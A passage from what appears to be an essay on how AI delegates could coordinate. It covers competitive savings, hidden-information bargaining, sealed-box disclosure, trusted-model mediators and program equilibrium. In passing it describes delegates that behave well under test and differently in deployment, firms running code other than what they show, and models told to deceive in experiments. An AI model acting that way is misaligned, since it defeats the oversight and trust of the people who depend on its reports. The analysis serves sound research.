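Christiano also had an argument that holds even if the delegates never make a deal. Critch feared that companies interested only in acquiring resources would outgrow those that spend some of theirs on human ends. Christiano agreed, but thought the gap would widen very slowly. He estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99% of income and another reinvests only 95%, the second saver's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

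If a party's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction it saves, its wealth is multiplied by G^(s/S), where s is the party's savings rate, S is the average rate, and G is the factor by which the whole economy grows. Its share of total wealth is therefore multiplied by G^(s/S − 1). The results below assume an average savings rate of 99% and 10,000-fold growth.

| Own savings rate | Share left, as a percentage of the original share | Growth in own wealth |
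|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |

The loss at a 95% savings rate is smaller than Christiano said, which helps his case. But the loss rises steeply as the savings rate falls, so his argument depends on his view that keeping people safe at their present standard of living would take very little of a fast-growing economy. That is reasonable for manufactured goods, since a fixed amount of spending becomes a smaller fraction of income as income grows. It is less certain for farmland, whose supply hardly grows. The party saving 50% ends up 105 times richer, but would have to bid for land against others whose wealth has grown 10,000-fold.

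The argument also assumes that everyone earns the same return on what they save. If a company saves as much as its rivals but human oversight halves its return, its growth rate halves too, and its share falls to 1%, just as if it had consumed half its income. Paying 4% of income to shareholders is therefore very different from holding meetings that slow the whole company. The boards in Critch's example hold such meetings, so the calculation is reassuring for them only if the meetings slow growth by only a few per cent.

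Finally, the argument assumes that the slow saver can keep what it owns. Christiano named insecure property and war between blocs with different savings rates as the most obvious ways competition could do harm, and said that we would then want to study the treaties people might use to prevent such wars. He added that taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than the differences in their savings rates amount to. If low-tax countries gradually won out, that too would be slow compared with the rate at which wars take property away. His argument removes one reason for needing coordination, the gradual pressure to save more, but relies on states to keep the peace and enforce ownership.

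Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny. He worried about the early period, when several powers are developing transformative AI at once. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture grows up that favours efficiency over everything else. It develops through changes that are each too subtle to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate it, but over time they add up and make A more productive than B. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, so B lets a similar one develop. The subculture's AI systems can be perfectly aligned with its members, who do not care whether humanity survives.

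Christiano asked why the subculture would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence. Critch answered that their easiest way to do so would often be to copy the subculture or invest in it, and that groups with simple, shared values may find it easier to coordinate. Christiano doubted this, arguing that competition would not favour sharing because an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold its methods. Critch replied that two automated companies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. But that is an ordinary bargain, which companies that care about people could make too.

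Christiano argued more convincingly about shared values, but Critch's stronger point was in the Production Web story, where automated companies win because they complete deals faster. Speed raises the return on each unit saved, and the savings calculation omits such differences in return. Whether Critch's worry is justified therefore depends on how much keeping people in control slows a company, and neither man offered a measurement.

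### People with little to invest

The savings argument applies to people who own assets that grow, but most people live mainly on their wages, and governments depend on their work and taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that economies and states serve people partly because they need them, and that they need them less as AI replaces human labour. For example, a government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less need to keep its citizens content. They concluded that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent a permanent loss of human influence.

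The objection from aligned delegates also applies here. If ordinary people have honest assistants, the assistants can warn them early, while they still have jobs and votes that count, and help them organise. This objection is serious as long as change is slow enough and the assistants are widely available. It gets weaker the longer people wait, because an assistant can bargain only with what its principal has to offer, and someone whose labour nobody needs can no longer threaten to strike.

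## When the obstacle is hidden information

Two sides can miss a mutually beneficial deal because each knows something the other does not. A buyer knows the most it would pay, a seller knows what the sale would cost it, and a general staff knows how good its army is. They could find the deal by telling the truth, but each side gets better terms if it misleads the other. The boards that drop their check-ins have a different problem, since more information would not help them. A useful test of whether hidden information is the obstacle in a real case is whether the parties would agree if each could see the other's figures.

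### Why states fight over what they could divide

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon started from the fact that war is costly. Suppose two states can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each state, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. Such divisions exist whenever neither state enjoys gambling and the thing they are arguing about can be divided.

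If each state is sure it would win, each expects $80 from war and no division satisfies both. Fearon did not think this confidence was enough to explain war between rational leaders. Each leader should realise that the other knows things he does not. By sharing what they know, they could reach a common estimate and find a deal, so an explanation also has to show what stops them from sharing.

A variation on his example, with invented numbers, shows how hidden information can cause war. State A proposes a division of $100, and state B accepts it or fights. War costs each state $20. A weak B would win 30% of the time and a strong B 60%, so war is worth $10 on average to a weak B and $40 to a strong one. A thinks there is a three-quarters chance that B is weak. If A offers $40, B always accepts and A keeps $60. If A offers $10, a weak B accepts and A keeps $90, while a strong B fights and leaves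 A with $20 on average. The low offer is therefore worth an average of $72.50 to A, which is more than $60, so A makes it and accepts a one-quarter chance of war. A strong B would like to tell A that it is strong, but a weak B would say the same thing to get $40 instead of $10, so A ignores the claim.

Fearon found this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings. Their foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state that wants to be believed has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and this can bring war closer.

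*War Is in the Error Term*, a later article, objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, A makes the same low offer every time and usually gets peace. A tool that reveals B's strength would lower the risk of war, but nobody could later identify a war it had prevented. The tool also wouldn't help with Fearon's other main cause of war, that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both causes to states racing to build AI and treats the lack of trust as more important.

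### What hidden information costs two firms

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that one buyer and one seller face a similar problem when each knows only their own valuation of an item. The theorem assumes that the two valuations are independent and that their possible ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile. If both parties can lie and can walk away, and no outsider adds money, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

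Suppose an AI company could license a testing tool to a rival. The buyer's value, v, and the seller's cost, c, which includes the advantage it gives up, are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale is worthwhile whenever v is greater than c, which is half the time. The average possible gain across all cases, including those where no sale is worthwhile, is 1/6.

In one simple procedure, the buyer and seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If the seller is honest, a buyer with a value of 0.8 gains 0.16 on average by writing 0.8, but 0.21 by writing 0.53, because the lower bid loses some sales but lowers the price of the rest. The seller has the same kind of reason to exaggerate its cost. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer with value v writes 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c writes 2c/3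 + 1/4, so they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.5 write 0.48 and 0.58, and miss a sale that would have gained them a total of 0.1.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure produces a larger total gain on average. On a square with v along one side and c along the other, the worthwhile sales fill a right triangle with legs of length 1, and the sales that happen fill one with legs of length 3/4. The chance of a sale is the triangle's area, so it falls from 1/2 to 9/32. The lost sales are those with the least to gain, so the parties still get about 84% of the possible gains. They do worse if the seller names a price and refuses to negotiate.

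| Procedure | Chance of a sale | Average gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know v and c | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best procedure with hidden values | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Seller names a final price | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |

An outsider with enough money could recover the rest. It would charge the buyer the cost the seller reported and pay the seller the value the buyer reported. Neither could improve its price by lying, so both would tell the truth. But the outsider would lose v − c on every sale, or 1/6 per meeting on average, which equals the total gain from the sales. An entry fee could not cover this loss, because a buyer with a value near 0 expects to gain almost nothing and would stay away.

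The theorem already allows for a perfectly honest mediator, so a cleverer or more trustworthy one that relies only on the parties' word cannot get past 84%. Aligned delegates cannot either, because a board can falsely tell its delegate that the tool is worth 0.53, and the delegate will sincerely argue from that figure. AI can do better only where it lets the parties prove what they would otherwise just assert. Accounts and test results can serve as proof, but how badly a board wants a deal, or how long a government would go on fighting, is much harder to document.

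### Revealing a secret only to someone who reciprocates

Sometimes hidden information comes out simply because the people who hold it can prove it. If sellers can cheaply prove the quality of their tools, the one with the best tool will do so. Buyers then know that any silent seller has a worse tool, so the next best seller has a reason to prove its quality too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several reasons unravelling can fail. For example, proof may be expensive, or the other side may not know whether any proof exists.

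Proof can also weaken the party that gives it. A buyer that proves it values a tool at 0.9 invites the seller to charge 0.9. *From Design to Disclosure (2024)*, a study of this kind of bargaining, finds that the informed party is sometimes worse off than if it could not prove anything. Japan faced a military version of this problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Fearon explains that the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply claimed to be that strong, and that revealing the plan of attack to prove it could have ruined the plan.

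DiGiovanni and Clifton model such a case, which fits states A and B. B can prove its strength by admitting A's inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is B's weak point. Suppose A gains 2 if it raids the weak point and loses 3 if it raids the other place. A will not raid if it has to guess, but it will once it knows. A strong B gets $40 whether it proves its strength or fights, because A offers no more than B could get by fighting. B will therefore keep the inspectors out if a raid would do even slight damage, and the war goes ahead.

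Their solution is for each party to hand its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that responds to the other party's device. The devices first check each other. If both are of the agreed kind, they exchange secrets and carry out the agreed actions. If one is not, the other reveals nothing and takes whatever action holds that device's party to the lowest payoff. A and B might agree that a strong B gets $45, a weak B gets $15, and A does not raid. A then averages $77.50 instead of $72.50, B is $5 better off whether it is weak or strong, and there is no war. The buyer and seller could agree to reveal v and c and trade at the midpoint whenever v is higher than c, which would recover the missing 16%.

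DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as the others could limit it to if it refused. That includes every outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The proof assumes that whatever a device discloses is true, that the device controls what its owner does, and that the parties have already settled on one outcome. A's promise not to raid must also still bind A after it learns where the weak point is.

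The simplest devices cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so two honest firms with slightly different software would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that predicts what the other program will do and cooperates if it expects cooperation. To stop the two from simulating each other forever, each occasionally cooperates without checking, which a cheat can exploit. If each skips the check 1% of the time, their formula gives the cheat an advantage of at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

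This work is theoretical and includes no experiment, and DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment (2025)* objects that it may be impractical for parties to reveal their strategies or source code, and that their devices may be incompatible. A neural network's commitments may be encoded in its parameters in a form that another company's system cannot read unless the developers have worked together. Showing the code could also expose one side's private information before the other side has revealed anything. As one remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other but can report only what the devices agree to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

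### Agents that inspect a secret and forget it

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) describe a similar box for selling inventions. An investor will not pay for an idea before seeing it, but no longer needs to pay afterward. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is hard to enforce because the inventor has to discover and prove the misuse. The box is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program inside.

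The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention. Inside the box, the seller's agent shows everything to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate a price. If both accept, the system releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either refuses, or time runs out, the system deletes the whole session. Suppose an invention is worth 10 with the buyer's help, and the seller could make 4 from it alone. Without protection, the seller keeps it secret and gets 4, while the buyer gets nothing. With the box, they split the extra 6 equally, so the seller gets 7 and the buyer gets 3.

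The agents do not have to be perfect. The seller's agent can reject an offer that is too low, and the budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay. In one of the paper's examples, inventions are worth between 0 and 1 and the seller is due 60% of the value. Without a budget limit, the buyer stops profiting on average once its agent's errors can reach 0.4, but with one, the buyer can tolerate errors of up to 0.6.

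The hardware is harder to rely on. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that people do break into such systems, and suggest splitting the secret among several providers so that no single provider can read it. They estimate how valuable a secret this could protect if five cloud companies each held a share and any three could reconstruct it. They assume a 4.4% chance of catching three companies that colluded, and a penalty of $7.5 billion for each, based on losing all future profit from the service. For a secret worth $1 billion, each of the three would expect to gain about $319 million and lose about $331 million, so cheating would leave them slightly worse off on average. They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc". A war plan or a leading AI company's training methods could be worth far more than $1 billion, and a government that ordered its own cloud companies to hand over their shares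 would not fear losing customers. In their model, a seller whose secret is worth more than the system can protect reveals only part of it.

Forgetting also does not hide the result of the talks. Stephenson and colleagues point out that a system that proves only a single fact about a secret can still help a rival. During the Second World War, learning only that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. If a box showed Russia only a proposed settlement, generous terms for Japan would still have suggested that Japan was stronger than it looked. Russia could then have refused the terms and strengthened its defences, unless it had bound itself to accept them before seeing them.

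In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether language models would use such a box. Ten models acted as the seller's agent for ten inventions, and another model scored how much they disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Each model answered five times per invention under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,000 runs.

| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
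|---|---|
| It is not in a sealed environment | 0.303 |
| It is in one, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It is in one, and a check confirms this | 0.468 |
| It is in one, but the check fails | 0.091 |

Every model became more guarded after a failed check. A successful check added little on average to the effect of the bare claim, but responses varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.569 to 0.163. In an earlier trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, Bottazzi and Park found that models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under these terms than when they negotiated normally.

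The main experiment used no sealed hardware and simulated the results of the checks. Its scores measure how models react to text about security, and a model that distrusts such text is not obviously wrong, since a dishonest host could fake it. In practice, a firm's engineers could check the hardware's certificate themselves before loading the secret, then tell their delegate to speak freely. The experiment is better evidence against letting the delegate judge whether the hardware is secure than against using the hardware.

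### Evidence that is true but selected

A seller can mislead a buyer without saying anything false. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item on offer, which is actually an elephant, can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol. They argue that the buyer's agent should see the item itself, so that it knows what else to ask about. This works for an invention that can be shown to the agent in full. It works less well when a company wants to show a rival that its new model is safe, because the company chooses which test results the rival's agent sees.

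Suppose an unsafe model passes a certain test half the time. If the company can run the test five times and submit only the best result, it will have a pass to show 31 times out of 32. The box can confirm that nobody altered the result, but the rival learns almost nothing from it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models this problem with a sender who privately chooses which evidence to look for and which to reveal.

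A company that ran only one test can still lose out because others suspect it ran more and hid the results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and reveal whichever results it likes. The sender can never do as well as it would if it could bind itself to the one test, provided that it would gain from running extra tests secretly and that the receiver is unsure enough how many it can run.

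Two companies can reduce the problem by agreeing on the tests in advance and running them all inside the box. Neither can then hide a bad result from those tests, but the box has no record of tests run elsewhere. To rule those out, someone has to check physical facts, such as how the company used its computers, and be free to search its other records. A rival can't do this without learning the secrets the box was meant to protect, so the job has to go to an auditor, an inspector or a court that both sides accept, with a penalty for withholding documents. Inspectors can use a sealed machine to avoid carrying secrets away, but they still need the right to enter.

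### A trusted model as go-between

In the NDAI scheme, each side brings its own agent. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that both sides use a capable AI model as the trusted third party. Cryptographers can already design calculations on private data that reveal only the answer, such as which of two people is richer, but many tasks are too complicated for these methods to be practical. A model could, for instance, read two companies' confidential safety reports and reveal only whether both companies have found the same fault.

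The parties would first agree on the model, the question and the permitted answers. Each would then submit its data, and the model would return one of those answers. Shumailov and colleagues add explicit controls on where information can flow, and require the model to keep nothing between uses. They report that this approach can already solve some simple, classic cryptographic problems. Those solutions are easy to judge because the right answer is known, but there is no known right answer to whether a rival's safety plan is adequate. A company that loses on that question will also want to know why, and the model cannot fully explain without revealing the other side's data.

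The scheme assumes that both sides trust the model, but rivals have good reasons not to. Shumailov and colleagues work at Google, whose competitors might hesitate to let a Google model judge between them and Google. The United States and China would have the same difficulty with a model from either country. Sealed hardware can certify which model ran, but not whether its developer trained it to favour one side in rare cases. If both sides can study the model beforehand, they may find hidden bias, but each side can also search for wording that makes the model favour that side.

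If two models, one from each side, share the job and act only when they agree, each owner has a veto. Each owner can then train its model to hold out for better terms, which returns the parties to bargaining. Putting separate delegates in one box requires less trust, because the shared program only passes messages, releases an agreed result and deletes the rest, and is short enough for both sides' engineers to read. Both sides still have to trust the chip it runs on, although splitting the secret among providers in different countries would make them less dependent on any one chip.

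When the go-between must use judgement, engineering can narrow the disagreement over who built it but cannot end it. Rivals that use a common model need somebody they both accept to choose it, test it, keep it unchanged and hear complaints about its mistakes. A standards body could do this for firms, much as an arbitration institute keeps a list of arbitrators. States would have to create such a body by treaty or agree on an existing one, and do so before either knew which side the model would favour.

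## Commitments between delegates that can read each other's code

When a human negotiator promises to cooperate if the other side does, the other side has no way to inspect the negotiator's intentions, but a software delegate can share the code that determines what it will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, says this difference matters because two programs with full access to each other's code can cooperate in games where ordinary theory predicts that both will defect. If so, the boards with automated chief executives might escape their dilemma without a mediator or a court.

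*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave this idea its standard form. Instead of choosing an action, each owner submits a program that receives the text of the other programs and then outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no owner would gain by replacing only its own. This works because a program is both a set of instructions and text that another program can read.

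For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz used a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both boards submit this program, both firms keep their check-ins and each gets 3. If only A submits a different program, B's program drops B's check-ins and A gets at most 2. So neither board gains by changing its program, even though they play only once. The payoffs are the same as with the mediator, but no third party decides anything.

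This program, like DiGiovanni and Clifton's simplest devices, is weak because it compares only text. Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the copy runs. Rival firms could agree on an exact text, but then one firm's routine software update would end the cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason.

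### Programs that look for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) bases cooperation on the opponent's behaviour instead of a comparison of texts. Its program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so it can cooperate with programs whose code is quite different from its own. It is also safe from exploitation as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too.

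Two such programs cooperate when they meet, though this is harder to predict because each needs a proof about the other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% guessed incorrectly that the search for a proof would run out and that the programs would defect.

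The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Showing that a statement would be true if it had a proof does not normally show that it is true. Löb found that if a proof system can prove this "if" about a particular statement, it can also prove the statement itself. The condition holds for the statement "both programs cooperate", because finding a proof of it is what makes them cooperate. In outline, the argument has four steps:

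1. Write a sentence, S, that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The programs can check that proof, and combining it with what S states gives them a proof that both cooperate.
3. A proof that both cooperate makes both cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what S states, so the reasoning up to this point is a proof of S.
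4. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

Bárász and colleagues assumed programs with unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch later proved a version of their result for programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough. The limit can change the outcome. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because proving that the opponent will defect takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

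Searching every possible text in alphabetical order for a proof would take far too long, because the time grows exponentially with the proof's length. But the theorem holds whatever the order of the search, so a firm could attach the proof to its code for the programs to try first. They would then finish in a fraction of a second.

### Programs that run each other

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. DiGiovanni and Clifton later extended this design to players with private information.

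When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of ending in cooperation. Otherwise, it starts another simulation inside it. The chain averages about a hundred simulations. The last one ends in cooperation, the one before copies it, and so on back to the start, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. With the boards' payoffs, a rival that always defects gets 4 in 1% of cases and 2 in the rest. Its average is 2.02, below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

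The three designs respond differently to the same opponents. The second row assumes a long enough search for a proof.

| Program | Same program with a comment added | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares texts | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Looks for a proof | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Simulates, with a 1% chance of cooperating outright | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 99% of the time |

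### Designs that do the opposite of what they seem to

Critch and colleagues compared two programs that look for proofs but have different defaults. The default-defect program, DUPOC, works like FairBot with a limit on proof length. The default-cooperate program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with long enough searches defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems the friendlier design because it never takes advantage of an opponent that cooperates. Löb's theorem applies to them as well, but the self-fulfilling statement is now "both programs defect".

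They left open what happens when the two designs meet. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for a proof system they specified in full. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other, and they showed that the same swap turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. A board that chose CUPOD, the friendlier design, would get 1, and its rival would get 4.

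Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in what Critch and colleagues wrote about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues had stated in an exercise that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a long enough search, it defects against every opponent. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. If the program finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the statement is true whatever the opponent does. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the program finds such a proof.

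The program was a few lines long, and its designers were specialists who had the complete code. A firm that publishes its delegate's code may therefore commit itself to something it did not intend. Duclaux and colleagues reduced this risk by having a computer check their proofs, which run to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings of the twelve programs in their main catalogue. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about how long it takes to prove that another program's search will fail.

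The same question affects PrudentBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This lets PrudentBot defect against programs that cooperate with everyone. Critch and colleagues think this could be useful in a large population, because programs that cooperate with everyone help the programs that exploit them survive. Duclaux and colleagues showed that a version of PrudentBot with limited search exists, but whether two copies of it cooperate depends on the unsolved question.

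### Readable promises between human institutions

People already make some conditional promises. When a shop advertises that it will match any competitor's lower price, it publishes a rule for responding to its rivals. A competitor that cuts its price then wins few customers, since the shop's price falls too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites earlier research showing that such clauses can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, in which case the sellers cooperate at their customers' expense. Software can make conditional promises depend on far more detail.

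Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could do something similar. Each would adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, and would let the other's representatives inspect its rules, culture and staff. Both would then sign a statement predicting they will cooperate. The statement comes true because both sides read it and act on their policies, even though it is not a contract and adds no enforcement.

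They also argue that rivals need to know a good deal about each other to settle on any equilibrium, and could use the same openness to reveal commitments. However, an ordinary equilibrium only requires a firm to predict what its rival will do, while a conditional commitment requires it to know how the rival would respond to each of its possible choices, including choices it never makes. A board can also repeal its policy after the inspectors leave. Software is better here only if its owner cannot replace the program once the other side has read it.

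### Language models that read each other's programs

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that a 2013 tournament gave each human-written program its opponent's source code, but analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

Language models might do better, because they can judge what code will probably do without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* with 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and hid the programs' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code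 with a random string. Models were less accurate with programs that made random choices.

Accuracy of 88% could be enough to support cooperation between the boards. If each delegate cooperates when it judges the other's code to be cooperative, and each judgement has an independent 12% chance of being wrong, a firm with cooperative code gets 2.88 on average, while a firm whose code always defects gets 2.24. But the programs in the test were not disguised, and a firm would do better by defecting if its code could pass as cooperative more than 44% of the time. The test also didn't include opponents that read code, and it is harder to predict how two programs will respond to each other.

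In a second experiment, two copies of the language model Kimi K2 each wrote a program, and the programs played each other for ten rounds. Each copy then saw the results and its opponent's last program, and wrote a new program. Each of the ten separate runs consisted of ten such cycles. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies only to maximise their points, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the opponent takes coins of their colour.

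The copies with deceptive or purely selfish instructions took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could end up dominant. In the Coin Game, the purely selfish type always took over.

These results are weaker evidence about commitment than they seem. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten stages and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models moved towards simple programs like tit for tat, which respond to past moves and don't need to read the opponent's code. Tit for tat works because the players meet again, so repetition may explain much of the cooperation. The models could also replace their programs at every stage, whereas a firm deciding whether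 to release a dangerous system may need a promise that holds the first time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study in which agents that learned by trial and error could see each other's strategies but still failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of programs and credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with publishing the idea first.

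### From short programs to neural networks

The programs in the theorems are a few lines long, while a modern delegate is a neural network with billions of parameters. Critch and colleagues argue that their results could extend to any reasoner that can describe programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and keep track of the resources each derivation uses. They expect highly general AI systems to have these abilities. These abilities would help a delegate read another delegate, but the other delegate must also be readable, and nobody can prove from a large network's parameters that it will keep a promise. Duclaux and colleagues call this a main obstacle to using the theory, and hope that tools for interpreting networks will help.

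A delegate may not need certainty that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues designed a version of DUPOC that still needs a proof, but only that its opponent will cooperate with at least some probability q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q itself. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or 90% if q is 95%.

Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only a probability estimate of which opponent it faced. They used eight known programs and simulated populations in which the more successful ones spread. When programs could identify their opponents exactly, every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. The researchers then varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity a program could remove. In one series, programs cooperated only if they put the probability of facing an opponent they would cooperate with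 at 80% or more. All the programs defected when they could remove 47% of the uncertainty, but all cooperated when they could remove 48%. Programs that required complete certainty cooperated only under complete transparency.

This suggests that partial openness between rivals could be useful. The exact threshold means little outside the simulation, because the programs had to distinguish between only eight possible opponents, while a real rival can write a new program designed to look cooperative.

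One way round the problem is for a neural network to negotiate and then hand over to a short program that both sides can read. This suits decisions that a few lines of code can describe and carry out, such as releasing a payment or blocking a server from starting a job without two approvals. It suits the boards' check-ins less well, because a program can schedule a meeting and suspend the chief executive if the meeting doesn't take place, but it can't determine whether the directors asked any serious questions.

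Readable code is also useless if the firm runs something else. Suppose each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to its opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the only stable outcomes in which each player picks a single program are then those of the ordinary game. Both boards would then drop their check-ins. Testing a rival's delegate from outside has the same weakness if the delegate can tell a test from the real decision, because it can behave well during tests and differently afterward.

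In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs the programs that the players submit, so the code shown is the code run. Rival firms would need some other proof of which system is running. Tennenholtz also noted that the computer need not have the authority to carry out the actions that the programs choose. If it doesn't, A's directors could skip the check-ins even after A's program outputs "keep the check-ins".

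### Too many possible bargains

Even perfect transparency doesn't settle which deal to make. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support the same wide range of outcomes as DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices. For the boards, that means any achievable outcome that gives each at least 2. Both boards dropping their check-ins is still an equilibrium, because a board gains nothing by submitting a clever program to a rival that always defects.

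Lopsided deals are equilibria too. Suppose A demands that B always keep its check-ins, while A's program keeps A's own only 55% of the time, at random. If B's program does anything else, A's program drops A's check-ins altogether. Because B can read A's program, this demand is as credible as a fair promise would be. B gets 2.1 on average by accepting and at most 2 by refusing, so it accepts. A gets 3.45 on average, more than from equal cooperation.

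If A can publish its program first and cannot withdraw it, B's best response is to give in to A's demand. B could have made the same demand of A by publishing earlier, so each firm has a reason to commit before reading the other's code, and perhaps before properly checking its own. Researchers call this a commitment race. If both firms publish lopsided demands at the same time, neither demand is met and both firms drop their check-ins. A delegate that always waits, reads the rival's code and then makes the best available reply is the easiest to exploit.

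A firm can protect itself by committing early to a fair program. If B has already published DUPOC, A's lopsided program earns a payoff of only 2, because DUPOC finds no proof that A will cooperate. A then does best by cooperating fully. This defence works well for the boards because their positions are identical, which makes equal treatment the obvious deal. When one firm is larger or further ahead, each may sincerely consider a different deal fair, and their early commitments can conflict.

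The firms could also agree to exchange programs simultaneously and ignore any earlier commitment. This removes the advantage of committing first, but only if someone checks for firms that have already committed themselves and excludes them.

### Making a clash less costly

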